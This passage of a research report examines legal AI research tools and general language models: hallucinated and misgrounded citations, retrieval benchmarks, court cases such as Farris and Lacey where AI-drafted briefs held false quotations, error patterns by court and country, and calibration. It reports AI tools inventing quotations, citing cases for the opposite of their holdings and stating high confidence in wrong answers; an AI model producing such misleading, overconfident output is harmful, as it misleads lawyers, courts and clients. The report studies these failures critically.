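In the third example, Lexis+ AI explained when police may search a car without a warrant. It said that if a driver cannot produce identification, officers may search places where the driver might have hidden a wallet. It attributed this rule to a California case, *Arturo D.*, and cited *People v. Lopez*, which overruled *Arturo D.* A court that overrules a case usually has to describe the old rule first, so its opinion can closely match a question about that rule, and one passage may read like current law. A lawyer who read *Lopez* in full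 would discover the mistake, but one who looked only for a passage matching the answer might not.

### Why the least reliable claims may have no citation

Westlaw's tool often stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case at all. Magesh and colleagues conjecture that the tool wrote its answer first, then added citations in a second pass that left out any case with a red KeyCite flag. This would remove the citation without removing the sentence that relied on it.

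One example concerns the equity clean-up doctrine, which allows a court hearing a claim for an equitable remedy, such as an injunction, to decide related legal claims too. Westlaw's tool stated the rule with a proper citation, then added an exception without one. The exception's wording appeared in a Missouri appeals court decision listed below the answer, but the Missouri Supreme Court had overruled that decision on the same point.

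The auditors suggest that Westlaw's tool may have filtered out citations to red-flagged cases but kept the sentences that relied on them. In their labeled sample, the tool sometimes discussed red-flagged cases but never cited one. This fits the conjecture but does not prove it, since a model could also have left out the citations without a filter. The suggestion applies only to Westlaw, and the product may have changed since 2024. If they are right, the filter made the claims most likely to be false the hardest to check. A safer design would remove the sentence as well, or show the case with its flag. Until vendors explain how they handle flagged cases, lawyers have good reason to be suspicious of an uncited sentence in an answer that otherwise cites its sources.

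### Why similar text is a poor guide to relevant law

Researchers usually measure a search system by its recall, the share of the relevant documents that it finds. Recall@10 counts only the first ten results:

Recall@10 = relevant documents in the first ten results / all relevant documents

*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) compared legal searches with ordinary ones. A bar exam question describes a situation involving particular people, while the passage that resolves it states an abstract rule, so the two share few words. On a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1, bar exam questions and their passages averaged 0.07, compared with 0.27 for Natural Questions, a standard set of general knowledge questions. Searches also found a far smaller share of the relevant passages for the bar exam questions.

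Later benchmarks used questions closer to legal practice. Zhao and colleagues used realistic queries about Canadian case law. Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues collected 170 queries from senior public defenders in New Jersey and used them to search legal briefs and official directives (*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, 2026). *TUSI* (2026) tested searches of Persian law.

| Benchmark | Results counted | Keyword search | Embedding search |
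|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (not legal), tested by Zheng and colleagues | First 10 | 40% | 69% |
| Bar exam questions, Zheng and colleagues | First 10 | 5% | 7% |
| Canadian case law, Zhao and colleagues | First 10 | 19% | 46% |
| Public defenders' queries, Stammbach and colleagues | First 5 | Not reported here | 37% |
| Persian law, *TUSI* | First 5 | Not reported here | 41% |

The embedding figures in the last three rows are for the best system in each test. Those in the first two rows are for one model, and a larger model outperformed it on the bar exam questions. None of these benchmarks tested Westlaw's or Lexis's own search, which can also use citators and editors' notes.

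In one of the Canadian queries, a user asked what happens to a former partner who keeps entering their home, even after the police got involved. Two of the systems returned a passage about police officers who entered a murder suspect's trailer without permission. Both texts involve police and an unwanted entry into a home, but in the passage the police are the intruders. A lawyer would see at once that the passage concerns a different area of law.

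Low recall can exaggerate the problem because several cases may support the same point. When experts reviewed the results for 30 of the Canadian queries, they found relevant cases missing from the original answer key. Adding those cases to the key substantially raised scores that reward putting relevant cases near the top, but it lowered recall for most systems because there were more cases to find.

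It is less clear how much the answers would improve with better search. Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, tested three embedding models on 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The best model found the right passage for 86% of the questions, compared with 52% and 53% for the others. When language models were given its results, they answered 94% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% to 77% with the others, and made fewer claims that the retrieved passages did not support. Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval matters most, but their company, Isaacus, sells the winning model. They also wrote each question to depend, as far as possible, on a single passage. Questions that require a lawyer to reconcile several cases leave more room for the reasoning errors that Westlaw's tool made.

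*TUSI*, however, reports that using the structure of legal documents as well as embeddings raised recall by up to 8 percentage points, but raised a language model's score on multiple-choice bar exam questions only from 36.8% to 37.7%. Stammbach and colleagues also describe a trial in which experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, Google's RAG tool, with a small set of relevant briefs. The defenders found problems in 66% of the answers, including incorrect references, missed legal nuances and irrelevant material. The public defender's office chose to build a search tool for its past briefs instead. It also decided against searching case law without information on which cases were still good law, because the results would be too unreliable.

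### What repeated searching and checking change

In newer "agentic" systems, the language model chooses a search, reads the results and decides whether to search again. This addresses one weakness of ordinary RAG because the model can work out the legal issue before it answers. Zheng and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by having a model write out the likely issues and rules before the search. Recall@10 on the bar exam questions rose from 5% to 11% for keyword search and from 7% to 16% for embedding search. Paraphrasing the question did not help, so the gain seems to come from the legal reasoning.

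Outside law, repeated searching has produced larger gains. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports that on searches requiring reasoning, recall for the first result rose from 8% with a single search to between 43% and 50% when the model could search repeatedly and open documents. In law, *LexPath* (2026) found that general techniques such as reranking, rewriting queries and searching over several turns brought limited and inconsistent gains. Its method, which models legal relevance directly, raised recall for the first five results by 5 to 15 points over the strongest alternative on four benchmarks.

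The best evidence on complete answers comes from *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The Vals AI team gave 13 general models, all released between February and June 2026, tools for searching the web and American case law. Practicing attorneys wrote the 413 questions and listed what each answer had to contain. An answer passed only if it met every requirement and its citations led to the authorities it named. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing on 42.9% of the questions with the tools and 8.7% without them. Access to sources made a large difference, but the team did not test the models limited to a single search, so the comparison does not show how much repeated searching adds.

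A failed answer could still be useful. The models earned between 68% and 86% of the available points on average, so most answers were partly right. Of all answers, 4.3% met every legal requirement and failed only because a link was invalid or did not lead to the authority claimed. A model can therefore do the research correctly and still give a false citation. The models also had more difficulty when they had to reconcile several conflicting authorities. Their answers to these questions passed 20% of the time, compared with 30% for other questions.

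More searching did not reliably produce better answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took the fewest steps of any model, about 12 per question, while Kimi K2.6 took almost 100 per question and passed only 15.5% of them. The stronger models spent more effort reading and verifying sources than running new searches. Because this compares different models, a given model might still do better with more time. Newer models have come out since the test, and Westlaw's Deep Research, which is still untested, may perform differently.

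An agent can also check a draft before the user sees it. Liu and colleagues built one that lists every citation, quotation and holding in a document, marks each as correct, hallucinated or pending, and keeps searching legal databases and the web to resolve the pending ones. To catch a misgrounded citation, such an agent has to judge whether the source supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test of general web research in which the linked page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search.

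Legal sources are harder to judge because a page can discuss the right doctrine without supporting the point it is cited for. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered real citations in court opinions and asked models to find the errors. The models caught at least 93% of citations to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of citations to the wrong page of the right case. They tended to accept a wrong page if it was on the same topic, much as an embedding search does.

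## Which false citations in court came from products sold to lawyers?

Court records link legal AI products to false citations in only a few dozen American cases involving lawyers. In most other cases where lawyers filed false citations, nobody recorded which tool they used. The clearest link is in *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), in which a lawyer filed a brief that began as a draft from Westlaw's CoCounsel and contained invented quotations. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (May 2025), a lawyer used two legal products and a general chatbot, and the record does not show which of them produced the errors.

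### Counting cases by product

Charlotin's database has a column for the AI tool behind each false filing. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn used a copy dated October 9, 2025, to count American cases involving lawyers. Vaquill AI did the same with a copy dated October 12, 2026.

| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American cases involving lawyers | 114 | 587 |
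| No tool named | 80 (70%) | 470 (80%) |
| Tool named | 34 (30%) | 117 (20%) |
| ChatGPT or another GPT model | 18 | About 57 |
| Legal product | 11 mentions | Roughly 30 to 40 |

Of the 11 mentions in 2025, six are of Westlaw, three of Lexis, one of CoCounsel and one of Archie, an assistant from the legal software company Smokeball. Some cases name more than one tool, so the mentions may come from fewer than 11 cases. The 2026 figure is a range because it depends on which products count as legal tools. It is 5% to 7% of all the entries, but a quarter to a third of those that name a tool.

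Most 2026 entries that don't name a tool have one of two labels. The 321 labeled "Implied" are cases where the court suspected AI but nobody admitted using it, according to Charlotin's definition, which Burton quotes in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*. Another 145 entries are labeled "Unidentified", which appears to cover people who admitted using AI without saying which tool.

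A product named in the column did not always generate the error with its AI. In *Gharavi v. Google* (January 2026), a lawyer's declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin criminal case. Charlotin lists the tool as Bloomberg Law and notes that the court blamed the lawyer's reliance on it and denied sanctions. It is unclear from his entry whether the citation came from an AI feature or another part of the service. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit case with 16 fabricated quotations, the lawyer named Casetext and vLex among her sources, but Vaquill AI notes that the court did not determine which source produced the errors.

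The counts also cannot show whether legal products are safer than ChatGPT, which may lead the list only because more lawyers use it. LAist cites a survey in which 41% of law firms said they were using generative AI, but that figure is not broken down by product.

The counts probably miss some of the legal products' errors too, because these are more often misgrounded citations, which are harder to spot than invented cases. Courts do find many of them. As of October 19, 2026, 933 of the database's 2,203 matters worldwide involved a real authority that did not support the point (Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*). But judges have more reason to read citations closely once they have found an invented case, so a brief that cites only real cases may never get that scrutiny.

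### United States v. Farris

John Farris pleaded guilty in a federal case in Kentucky, and the trial judge applied a sentencing enhancement for his leadership role in drug trafficking. Steven Howe, appointed by the court to represent him at public expense, appealed the enhancement. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), three Sixth Circuit judges set the appeal aside to deal with Howe's briefs.

The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". The file's metadata also gave "CoCounsel" as the author, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'*. The judges then checked the citations and found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources.

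| Source cited | What the brief claimed | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary to the federal Sentencing Guidelines | A quotation that mere presence or knowledge does not make someone a participant | The commentary has no such sentence |
| *United States v. Washington* (2013) | The court reversed a leadership enhancement, with a quotation explaining why | The court upheld the enhancement, and the quotation is false |
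| *United States v. Anthony* (2002) | The court vacated an enhancement because there was "no evidence" that the defendant directed anyone | The court vacated it over a counting method, the defendant had conceded his role as a director, and the quotation is false |

The judges also searched other relevant authorities for similar wording and found none, so a mix-up between two cases seemed unlikely. The reply brief repeated the quotations from *Washington* and *Anthony*.

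When the court ordered Howe to explain, he admitted using AI for both briefs. A staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. Howe then spent six hours adding to it in the same file, and followed the same process for the reply. He said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel, which his office had acquired in August 2025, and had never used it this way for an appeal. He had practiced for 40 years without being disciplined.

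Six hours of work on the brief did not expose the errors. Howe could have caught the worst of them by opening *Washington*, where the court reached the opposite result from the one he described. His account suggests that he treated the draft as something to build on, and a lawyer can spend hours improving a brief's arguments without reading the cases it cites.

The judges wrote that citing real authorities rather than fictitious cases "does not absolve him", since he had still given the court false quotations and misleading arguments. They also warned that the risks remain even when the tools come from "trusted legal technology providers", citing the audit by Magesh and colleagues.

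The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal and removed him from the case. It sent the opinion to its chief judge to consider discipline, and to the Kentucky Bar Association. Farris got a new lawyer and a new briefing schedule, which delayed the decision on his sentence.

The link to CoCounsel is unusually strong because the file itself supports Howe's admission that AI produced the three false quotations. However, the opinion does not include the original draft or the instructions the staff member gave, and it leaves unclear whether CoCounsel searched Westlaw's cases before writing or worked only from the uploaded documents and the model's training. If it did not search, the errors are little evidence of how well its research feature works, though they would still matter to a lawyer who assumed it had searched.

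### Lacey v. State Farm

*Lacey* was an insurance dispute in a federal court in Los Angeles. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to decide which documents State Farm could withhold as privileged. On April 14, 2025, Jackie Lacey's lawyers sent him a ten-page brief on the question. Wilner (2025) found in his sanctions order that about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way and at least two of the authorities did not exist.

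The errors came from an outline by Trent Copeland, a partner at the firm Ellis George. He sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates, the other firm on the case, without telling them that he had used AI. They put the material into the brief, and nobody checked it. K&L Gates blocked lawyers who lacked specific training from using AI tools, but that policy didn't cover research from another firm.

Wilner looked up some of the citations because he found them persuasive. He could not find one of the cases, *Booth v. Allstate*, or a long quotation attributed to a real case, and asked the lawyers about both. Within hours, they sent a new version that removed those two items but kept about half a dozen other errors, and they did not mention AI. He later wrote that he had almost included the false material in a judicial order.

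Copeland's sworn declaration, attached to the order, lists ten corrections. Two are for cases that appear not to exist. Six are for real cases cited with a false or inaccurate quotation, or with quotation marks around words that were not a quotation. The last two fix wrong page numbers.

None of these errors can be traced to a particular tool. Copeland wrote that he believed he had started with CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool, and had also briefly used Google's Gemini. He combined the results in his notes, and said it was unclear whether a tool had given him false information or he had copied something wrongly. His own mistakes might explain a few of the corrections, since a person taking notes could easily put quotation marks around a paraphrase, but they are a poor explanation for two nonexistent cases with full citations. Wilner blamed "AI tools" in general and did not decide which one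 had produced the errors.

In mitigation, Ellis George pointed out that Copeland had used tools designed for legal professionals. Wilner did not treat that as an excuse. He wrote that no reasonably competent lawyer should hand research and writing to this technology, particularly without checking the results. He struck the briefs, denied the discovery that Lacey wanted and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He declined to penalize any lawyer individually, partly because their apologies were sincere.

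The lawyers also argued that the brief had not misstated the law, since other cases supported the same points. Wilner called this "a pretty weak no-harm, no-foul defense". A false citation for a correct rule can survive a quick review, because a lawyer who knows the field may recognize the rule and assume that the citation is right too.

### What the vendor said

Thomson Reuters responded less than three weeks later in a post that describes the case without naming it. Assie (2025), in *AI in Legal*, wrote that the company had looked into the matter and seen nothing to suggest that the invented cases came from its products. Assie, who manages the company's business with large law firms, added that Quick Check, a Westlaw feature for reviewing briefs, identified all the problems with the quotations.

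The explanation is plausible for the two invented cases, since Gemini is a general chatbot. But the company was investigating its own products and did not publish the records it examined. Its denial also covers only the invented cases and does not explain the source of the false quotations, which made up a larger share of the errors. Assie attributed the early research to "a public large language model", but Copeland swore that he had also used CoCounsel and Westlaw's tool.

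Quick Check's success is evidence that software can catch false quotations. The Westlaw feature could have prevented the filing if anyone had run it, but a lawyer has to know to use it, and Lacey's lawyers each assumed that someone else had verified the citations.

Thomson Reuters has apparently not published a similar investigation of *Farris*. A month after that decision, the head of CoCounsel Litigation argued in general terms in *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It* (Colbert, 2026) that lawyers should ask whether they can verify a tool's output before they ask about speed or cost. Her advice would have helped Howe, but it leaves the lawyer responsible for errors whose frequency the company has not disclosed.

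In an undated marketing post about hallucinations in court, Thomson Reuters claims accuracy of 60–70% for "public AI" and "95%+" for systems built on curated legal databases. These figures are for two broad approaches, not for CoCounsel specifically, and the higher one is far above any accuracy that independent tests have measured for the company's research tools.

### Other cases that name a legal product

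According to Demir, a federal court in New York reviewed filings in *Mercante v. Tarzia* (October 2, 2026) whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. This use looks more like the task the 2024 audit tested, since the author relied on the tool for statements of law.

State Farm, the defendant in *Lacey*, has since had the same problem with its own lawyers. In *Meni-Siliga v. A's Contractor*, a homeowner's suit, they acknowledged that motions prepared with AI contained fabricated and inaccurate authorities. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658* records that one of the lawyers, Jacquelene Robinson, said she had used Irys, a legal AI tool, and had not verified some of the citations. Opposing counsel found the errors, and the firm apologized and filed corrected versions. If Irys invented the authorities, then a legal product fabricated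 them outright, but the account rests on Robinson's statement.

### How the errors compare with the audits

Howe's brief in *Farris* stated the opposite of the result in *Washington* and attributed an invented sentence to the real Guidelines commentary. These mistakes closely resemble two that Magesh and colleagues found in Westlaw's research tool, which stated the opposite of the holding in *Robers* and invented a paragraph in a bankruptcy rule.

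Lawyers who check their sources describe similar errors that never reach a court. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study, a public defender said that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite cases for principles the cases do not contain. Asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense, for example, an assistant might reply that the state's courts are split and cite a decision as setting conditions for the defense, but "the case does not say what the AI assistant said it says". This is one lawyer's impression, based on reading the cited cases.

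Despite the resemblance, the audit's error rates may not apply to briefs, because they come from research questions. Howe's office gave CoCounsel a set of documents and got back a draft that argued for one side. The draft misdescribed two cases, both in ways that helped Farris. This suggests that arguing for one side may have shaped the errors, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern. A brief also contains many citations, and a lawyer may add to it or correct it before filing. A test of drafting would have to start from case documents like Howe's and check every authority in the resulting draft.

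Courts could also establish more firmly where false citations came from. In *Mata*, the judge had the lawyer's ChatGPT history. The Sixth Circuit asked Howe who wrote the briefs, whether he had used AI and how he had checked the citations. A judge who also ordered a copy of the tool's original output could separate the tool's errors from the lawyer's without relying on the lawyer's memory or the vendor's investigation.

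## For which courts, periods and places are errors most common?

Language models that answer without searching make the most errors about law that people seldom write about. In American federal law, they make the most errors about lower court decisions, obscure cases, and the oldest and newest cases. The most detailed evidence comes from tests of 2023 models, but tests published in 2025 and 2026 found similar gaps in accuracy between countries. Search can supply much of the law that a model can't reproduce from its training, so the weak points of a product that searches depend more on what its database contains and what its search finds.

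### How the founding study worked

In 2023, Dahl and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, none of which could search. Newer models have long since replaced all four. The researchers drew 5,000 published cases at random from each of the three levels of the federal courts. They spread the sample evenly across years, and across circuits for the appeals courts and states for the district courts.

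The cases were sampled at random, so they include many decisions that lawyers rarely cite. Overall error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, but these rates don't measure how often the models err on the questions a lawyer would normally ask. The differences between courts and periods are more informative.

The 14 tasks ranged from naming the court that decided a case to stating the case's central holding. For nine of them, the researchers had records containing the right answer, so they could measure the share of wrong answers. They did not count a refusal as a hallucination.

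No such records existed for the other five tasks, which included summarizing a case's facts and its holding. For these, the researchers asked each question twice, at a temperature that lets the answers vary, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. Contradictory answers can't both be true, so at least one must be a hallucination. The method misses false answers that the model repeats, so it gives only a lower bound on the error rate.

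The rate at which a model contradicts itself is a lower bound on its error rate, and it can be far below the true rate. When asked what happened after a Supreme Court decision, GPT-4 contradicted itself only 8% of the time, because it tended to answer that the litigation had ended there. In fact, the Supreme Court often sends cases back to a lower court for more proceedings.

### Errors by level of court

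Dahl and colleagues pooled the tasks with recorded answers and found that the models made more errors about lower courts. The table gives GPT-4's error rates on four individual tasks. The rates in the last row come from the contradiction method, applied to 100 cases per court level.

| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
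| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| What is its central holding? | At least 60% | At least 83% | At least 77% |

The perfect score in the first row is little evidence that GPT-4 knew the cases, because the citation in each prompt identified the court. A citation names the reporter, the series of volumes that published the decision. *Brown v. Board of Education*, for example, is 347 U.S. 483, and "U.S." stands for the *U.S. Reports*, which contain only Supreme Court cases. The reporter for appeals decisions covers 13 courts, and the one for district decisions covers 94. Picking among them at random would give the wrong court 92% of the time for appeals decisions and 99% for district decisions, so GPT-4 did better than chance. But part of the rise in its error rate from 49% to 83% comes from the larger number of possible answers.

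The holding task doesn't have this problem, and it still shows a clear gap between the Supreme Court and the lower courts. The difference between appeals and district courts on that task is small enough to be due to chance.

By contrast, GPT-4 made more citation errors for the Supreme Court (69%) than for district courts (27%). Refusals may explain this. When Dahl and colleagues asked for a quotation without giving example answers, GPT-4's recorded error rate was 31% for Supreme Court cases and 0.1% for appeals cases. It is very unlikely to have memorized nearly every appeals decision, and the appeals error rate rose to 64% when the prompt included examples. A low error rate in this study can therefore mean that the model declined to answer, although the researchers report that refusals were generally rare.

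### Circuits, prominence and age

Dahl and colleagues compared the circuits by pooling the results of all four models on decisions since 1982. The models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and relatively well on the First, Second and Third, which cover much of the Northeast. They tended to do worse on circuits in the middle of the country.

The models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which surprised the researchers, since lawyers generally consider it the most influential appeals court. The study offers no explanation. A court's standing among lawyers is evidently an unreliable guide to how accurately a model will answer questions about its decisions. Differences between circuits were modest, with error rates on the researchers' map running from about 68% to 76%, a much narrower range than the one between levels of court.

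The models made fewer errors about prominent Supreme Court cases than about less prominent ones. Dahl and colleagues measured prominence with PageRank, which scores a case highly if many other cases cite it, especially cases that are often cited themselves. For every model except Llama 2, errors fell sharply above the 90th percentile of prominence.

Errors were most common for the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases, and least common for those of the Warren Court (1953–1969), which decided many of the landmark civil rights cases. A likely reason for the errors on new cases is that courts and scholars had not yet written much about them. The date when a model's training data ends is a less likely one, because the newest Supreme Court cases in the main sample are from 2015, years before that date for all four models.

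Models can also make errors when the law changes after their training data ends. LLRX describes a law school exam in which OpenAI's o3 model applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, a month after o3's training data ended. The doctrine's fame did not prevent the error and probably made it more likely, because much more had been written about *Chevron* than about most doctrines.

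### Why obscure cases are harder

Most of these patterns probably arise because some cases appear in the training text far more often than others. If thousands of passages connect a case with its author and holding, training makes those words very likely to follow its name. If only a few do, the model still generates an answer, but one that is common for questions of that kind.

When asked who wrote an opinion, the models named a small number of justices far more often than those justices appeared in the sample. Some of these justices were famous, but others are harder to explain. Llama 2 overused the name of Joseph Story, who wrote the *Amistad* opinion, while PaLM 2 overused that of John McLean, who is better known for his dissents. Such guesses are hard to spot because they name real justices. Dahl and colleagues also found that the models were overconfident and often accepted false premises,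 which makes these guesses more dangerous.

Newer models seem able to cite more of the less famous cases correctly. In the drafting test by Liu and colleagues, the GPT-3.5 versions mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations. For one GPT-4o version the median was 105, yet the GPT-4o versions of mid-2024 invented far fewer citations than the GPT-3.5 versions. This test was in one respect easier than the one by Dahl and colleagues, because the models could choose which cases to cite instead of being asked about cases picked at random.

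Models still recall citations poorly when they can't choose which cases to cite. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) gave 21 models without search a legal question based on a real American opinion from the past decade and asked for the authorities that the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. Citations that didn't match the court's were not necessarily false, since a model could name a relevant case that the court had left out. The study does not break down its results by court, and no newer test appears to have repeated the earlier comparisons across court levels and circuits. The differences probably still run in the same direction for models without search, but the 2023 percentages do not describe current models.

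### The same problem in three cities

Comparing a model's knowledge of two countries' laws is difficult because the laws differ. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, therefore compared answers to the same practical problems. They took 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit, removed clues about location, and set a version of each in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The problems concerned housing, employment, family, and crime or traffic. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, to name the relevant law and summarize it, and two lawyers compared the summaries with the laws' text.

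| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

A minor hallucination could be a citation to the wrong subsection for California's rule that landlords must return a deposit within 21 days. One major hallucination came when a model was asked what happens if a defendant in Sydney flees before the final court date. It cited a section on offenders who challenge the loss of their parole as the source of the court's power to issue an arrest warrant. Major errors were almost twice as common for Sydney as for Los Angeles, so small errors don't account for the gap between the two cities. Only 0.5% of answers cited a law that does not exist. Most errors were therefore false summaries of real laws or references to the wrong part of one.

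Curran and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may explain the gap, since California has 39 million people and New South Wales, Sydney's state, has 8 million. They could not inspect the data, but a comparison within Australia is consistent with this explanation. Hallucinations appeared in 39% of answers that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies nationwide, and in all 32 answers that cited New South Wales's Residential Tenancies Act.

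Subject matter could account for part of that difference, because housing questions had the highest error rate in all three cities. The way a place organizes its laws could matter too, because a model may be more likely to name the right law when there are fewer to choose from. The answers for Los Angeles cited only 37 different laws, mostly a few large California codes, compared with 78 for London.

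### Other countries and languages

Tests from 2026 extend the evidence beyond English-speaking countries, but most cover only one legal system each, so they can't show whether models perform better or worse on it than on another. *CrossLex* (2026) notes this weakness in earlier benchmarks and proposes testing the same facts under several legal systems.

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) compares two laws directly and separates the effect of language from that of place. Alrajeh asked three freely available models which article of a data protection law governs a given matter. Half the questions concerned the European Union's GDPR, which is widely discussed online, and half concerned Saudi Arabia's newer law. Each question had an Arabic and an English version.

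In Alrajeh's tests, the models named the right GDPR article 94% to 100% of the time, but the right Saudi article only 7% to 40% of the time. The language of the question made no consistent difference, so asking about Saudi law in English would help little. Because of usage limits, Alrajeh collected only about half of the planned answers, but the gap is far too large to be explained by the missing ones.

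The wrong answers were also plausible. Many cited an article within three of the correct one, and two articles, on consent and on the duty to inform people, appeared repeatedly in answers to unrelated questions. The earlier models similarly tended to name the same few justices. Alrajeh counts a real but wrong article as a fabrication, although under the definitions used for legal research tools it would be a misgrounded citation.

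*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without search on 1,042 questions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions that required a written answer, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for agreement with an expert's answer, a measure that also penalizes omissions. In a subset of those answers, only about half of the cited legal provisions were right. On the multiple-choice questions, the models did worst on procedural and administrative law, and only one of the 15 correctly answered a question about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling. Manrique and colleagues attribute that failure to the models' training cutoffs. But some of the models came out in 2026 and had probably seen text from after the ruling, so a lack of discussion of it may again be part of the reason.

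Error rates also vary by type of authority. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) checked the laws and precedents cited in answers from o3 and two older models. Of the references to precedents, 66.9% were false, compared with 14.8% of those to laws. A country has far more court decisions than statutes, and people write far less about most decisions than about statutes.

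### When the checking database is incomplete

A study that checks citations against an incomplete database can find patterns like these where none exist. Ovcharov (2026) found this problem in his own work and describes it in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*. He collected 400 answers to questions about Ukrainian law, 100 from each of four models, and checked whether the statute articles they cited appeared in a database built from citations in court decisions. Depending on the model, 15% to 21% of the citations were missing from the database, which looked like a hallucination rate.

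Ten weeks later, a routine update had expanded the database from about 467,000 citation records to 331 million. When he rechecked the same answers, the rate fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%.

The small database had missed real articles that courts seldom cite. If it contains a random share *p* of all citation records, and courts have cited an article *k* times, then

chance that the database contains the article = 1 − (1 − p)^k

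Here *p* was about 0.14%. An article that courts had cited 1,000 times had roughly a three in four chance of being in the database, while one they had cited ten times had a 1% to 2% chance. This simple model reproduced the original scores to within about two percentage points on average.

The missing articles also created false differences between areas of law. More than half of the family law citations in an average answer from Amazon's Nova Pro seemed not to exist when checked against the small database, but virtually all of them were in the large one. Ovcharov also looked up 54 citations that the small database had flagged in answers from a fifth system, and every one was to a real article. The large database flagged only four of the articles cited, and at least two of those were invented, including Article 393 of a housing code that ends at Article 193.

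The low rates are not evidence that the citations were good, because the check covers only whether the cited article exists. Ukrainian codes number their articles in sequence, so a guessed number within the range would usually pass. Most of the wrong Saudi articles in Alrajeh's test would also have passed such a check.

If the database used to check citations has poor coverage of trial courts or small states, genuine citations to them will look invented. This does not undermine the main findings by court and place, because Dahl and colleagues asked only about cases in their records, Curran and colleagues looked up each law, and Alrajeh used the official texts. It is a bigger risk for studies that let a model cite anything and then search for each citation automatically. The choice of database can also make a tool look too good. The fifth system searched the same collection of decisions that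 supplied the checking database, and it scored best when that database was small. A vendor that tests its tool's citations only against its own library could overrate the tool in the same way.

### What search changes

Search should remove differences in error rates that come only from a model's memory. A tool that finds the record of an obscure district court case can read the court and the judge from it as easily as it could for a famous case. Dahl and colleagues expected legal databases to "soon solve or at least mask" errors on such questions.

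According to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), systems with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete, whereas earlier systems invented citations. The 2024 audit of commercial products fits this pattern. Although every product had a legal library to search, authority that was outdated or from the wrong jurisdiction was a recurring cause of hallucinated answers.

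Legal AI tools are particularly weak on questions about several jurisdictions at once. In the 2025 Vals AI study, scores were on average 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though that is too few questions for a precise estimate. ChatGPT was the only participant whose average did not fall. On the only question about all 50 states, one legal product timed out and another relied on an incomplete secondary source. ChatGPT and the lawyers answered it correctly but cited weak sources.

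These failures have more to do with coverage and search than with fame. A publisher's database may lack a very recent rule that is already on a government website, while the open web may lack a decision that the publisher has. The amount of text to search also varies by state. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) counted about 4,700 sections in Illinois's statutory code and nearly 160,000 in California's, though some of that difference may reflect how each state divides its laws. California did well in the tests of memory, but the size of its code could make it harder for a search to find the one section that applies.

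When the search fails, the old pattern can return because the model may answer from memory. *Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context* (2026) warns that Bangladeshi statutes are largely absent from standard training data, so a model has no reliable memory of them to use. If the search failed on a well-known American doctrine, the model might still answer correctly.

Nobody appears to have published a test that breaks down a commercial product's errors by level of court or by circuit. The closest is Afane and colleagues' fifty-state test of Westlaw's and Lexis's survey tools, but it covers only unemployment insurance statutes. A lawyer can ask a vendor which trial courts its database includes and how soon it adds new decisions. If the relevant court is missing, a search that finds no cases shows only that there are none in the database.

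## Do the models know when they are wrong about the law?

General language models usually express more confidence in their legal answers than their accuracy justifies. In an October 2026 test, a recent OpenAI model picked a holding on 60% of the questions that offered no correct one, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 91%. Confidence scores from some other models help separate right answers from wrong ones, but readers normally see only the finished text and its citations.

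### Measuring calibration

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, express calibration as a condition that has to hold at every confidence level p:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

To test this, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, called bins, and often use ten bins of equal width. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of each bin:

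ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and Σ means adding up the results for all bins.

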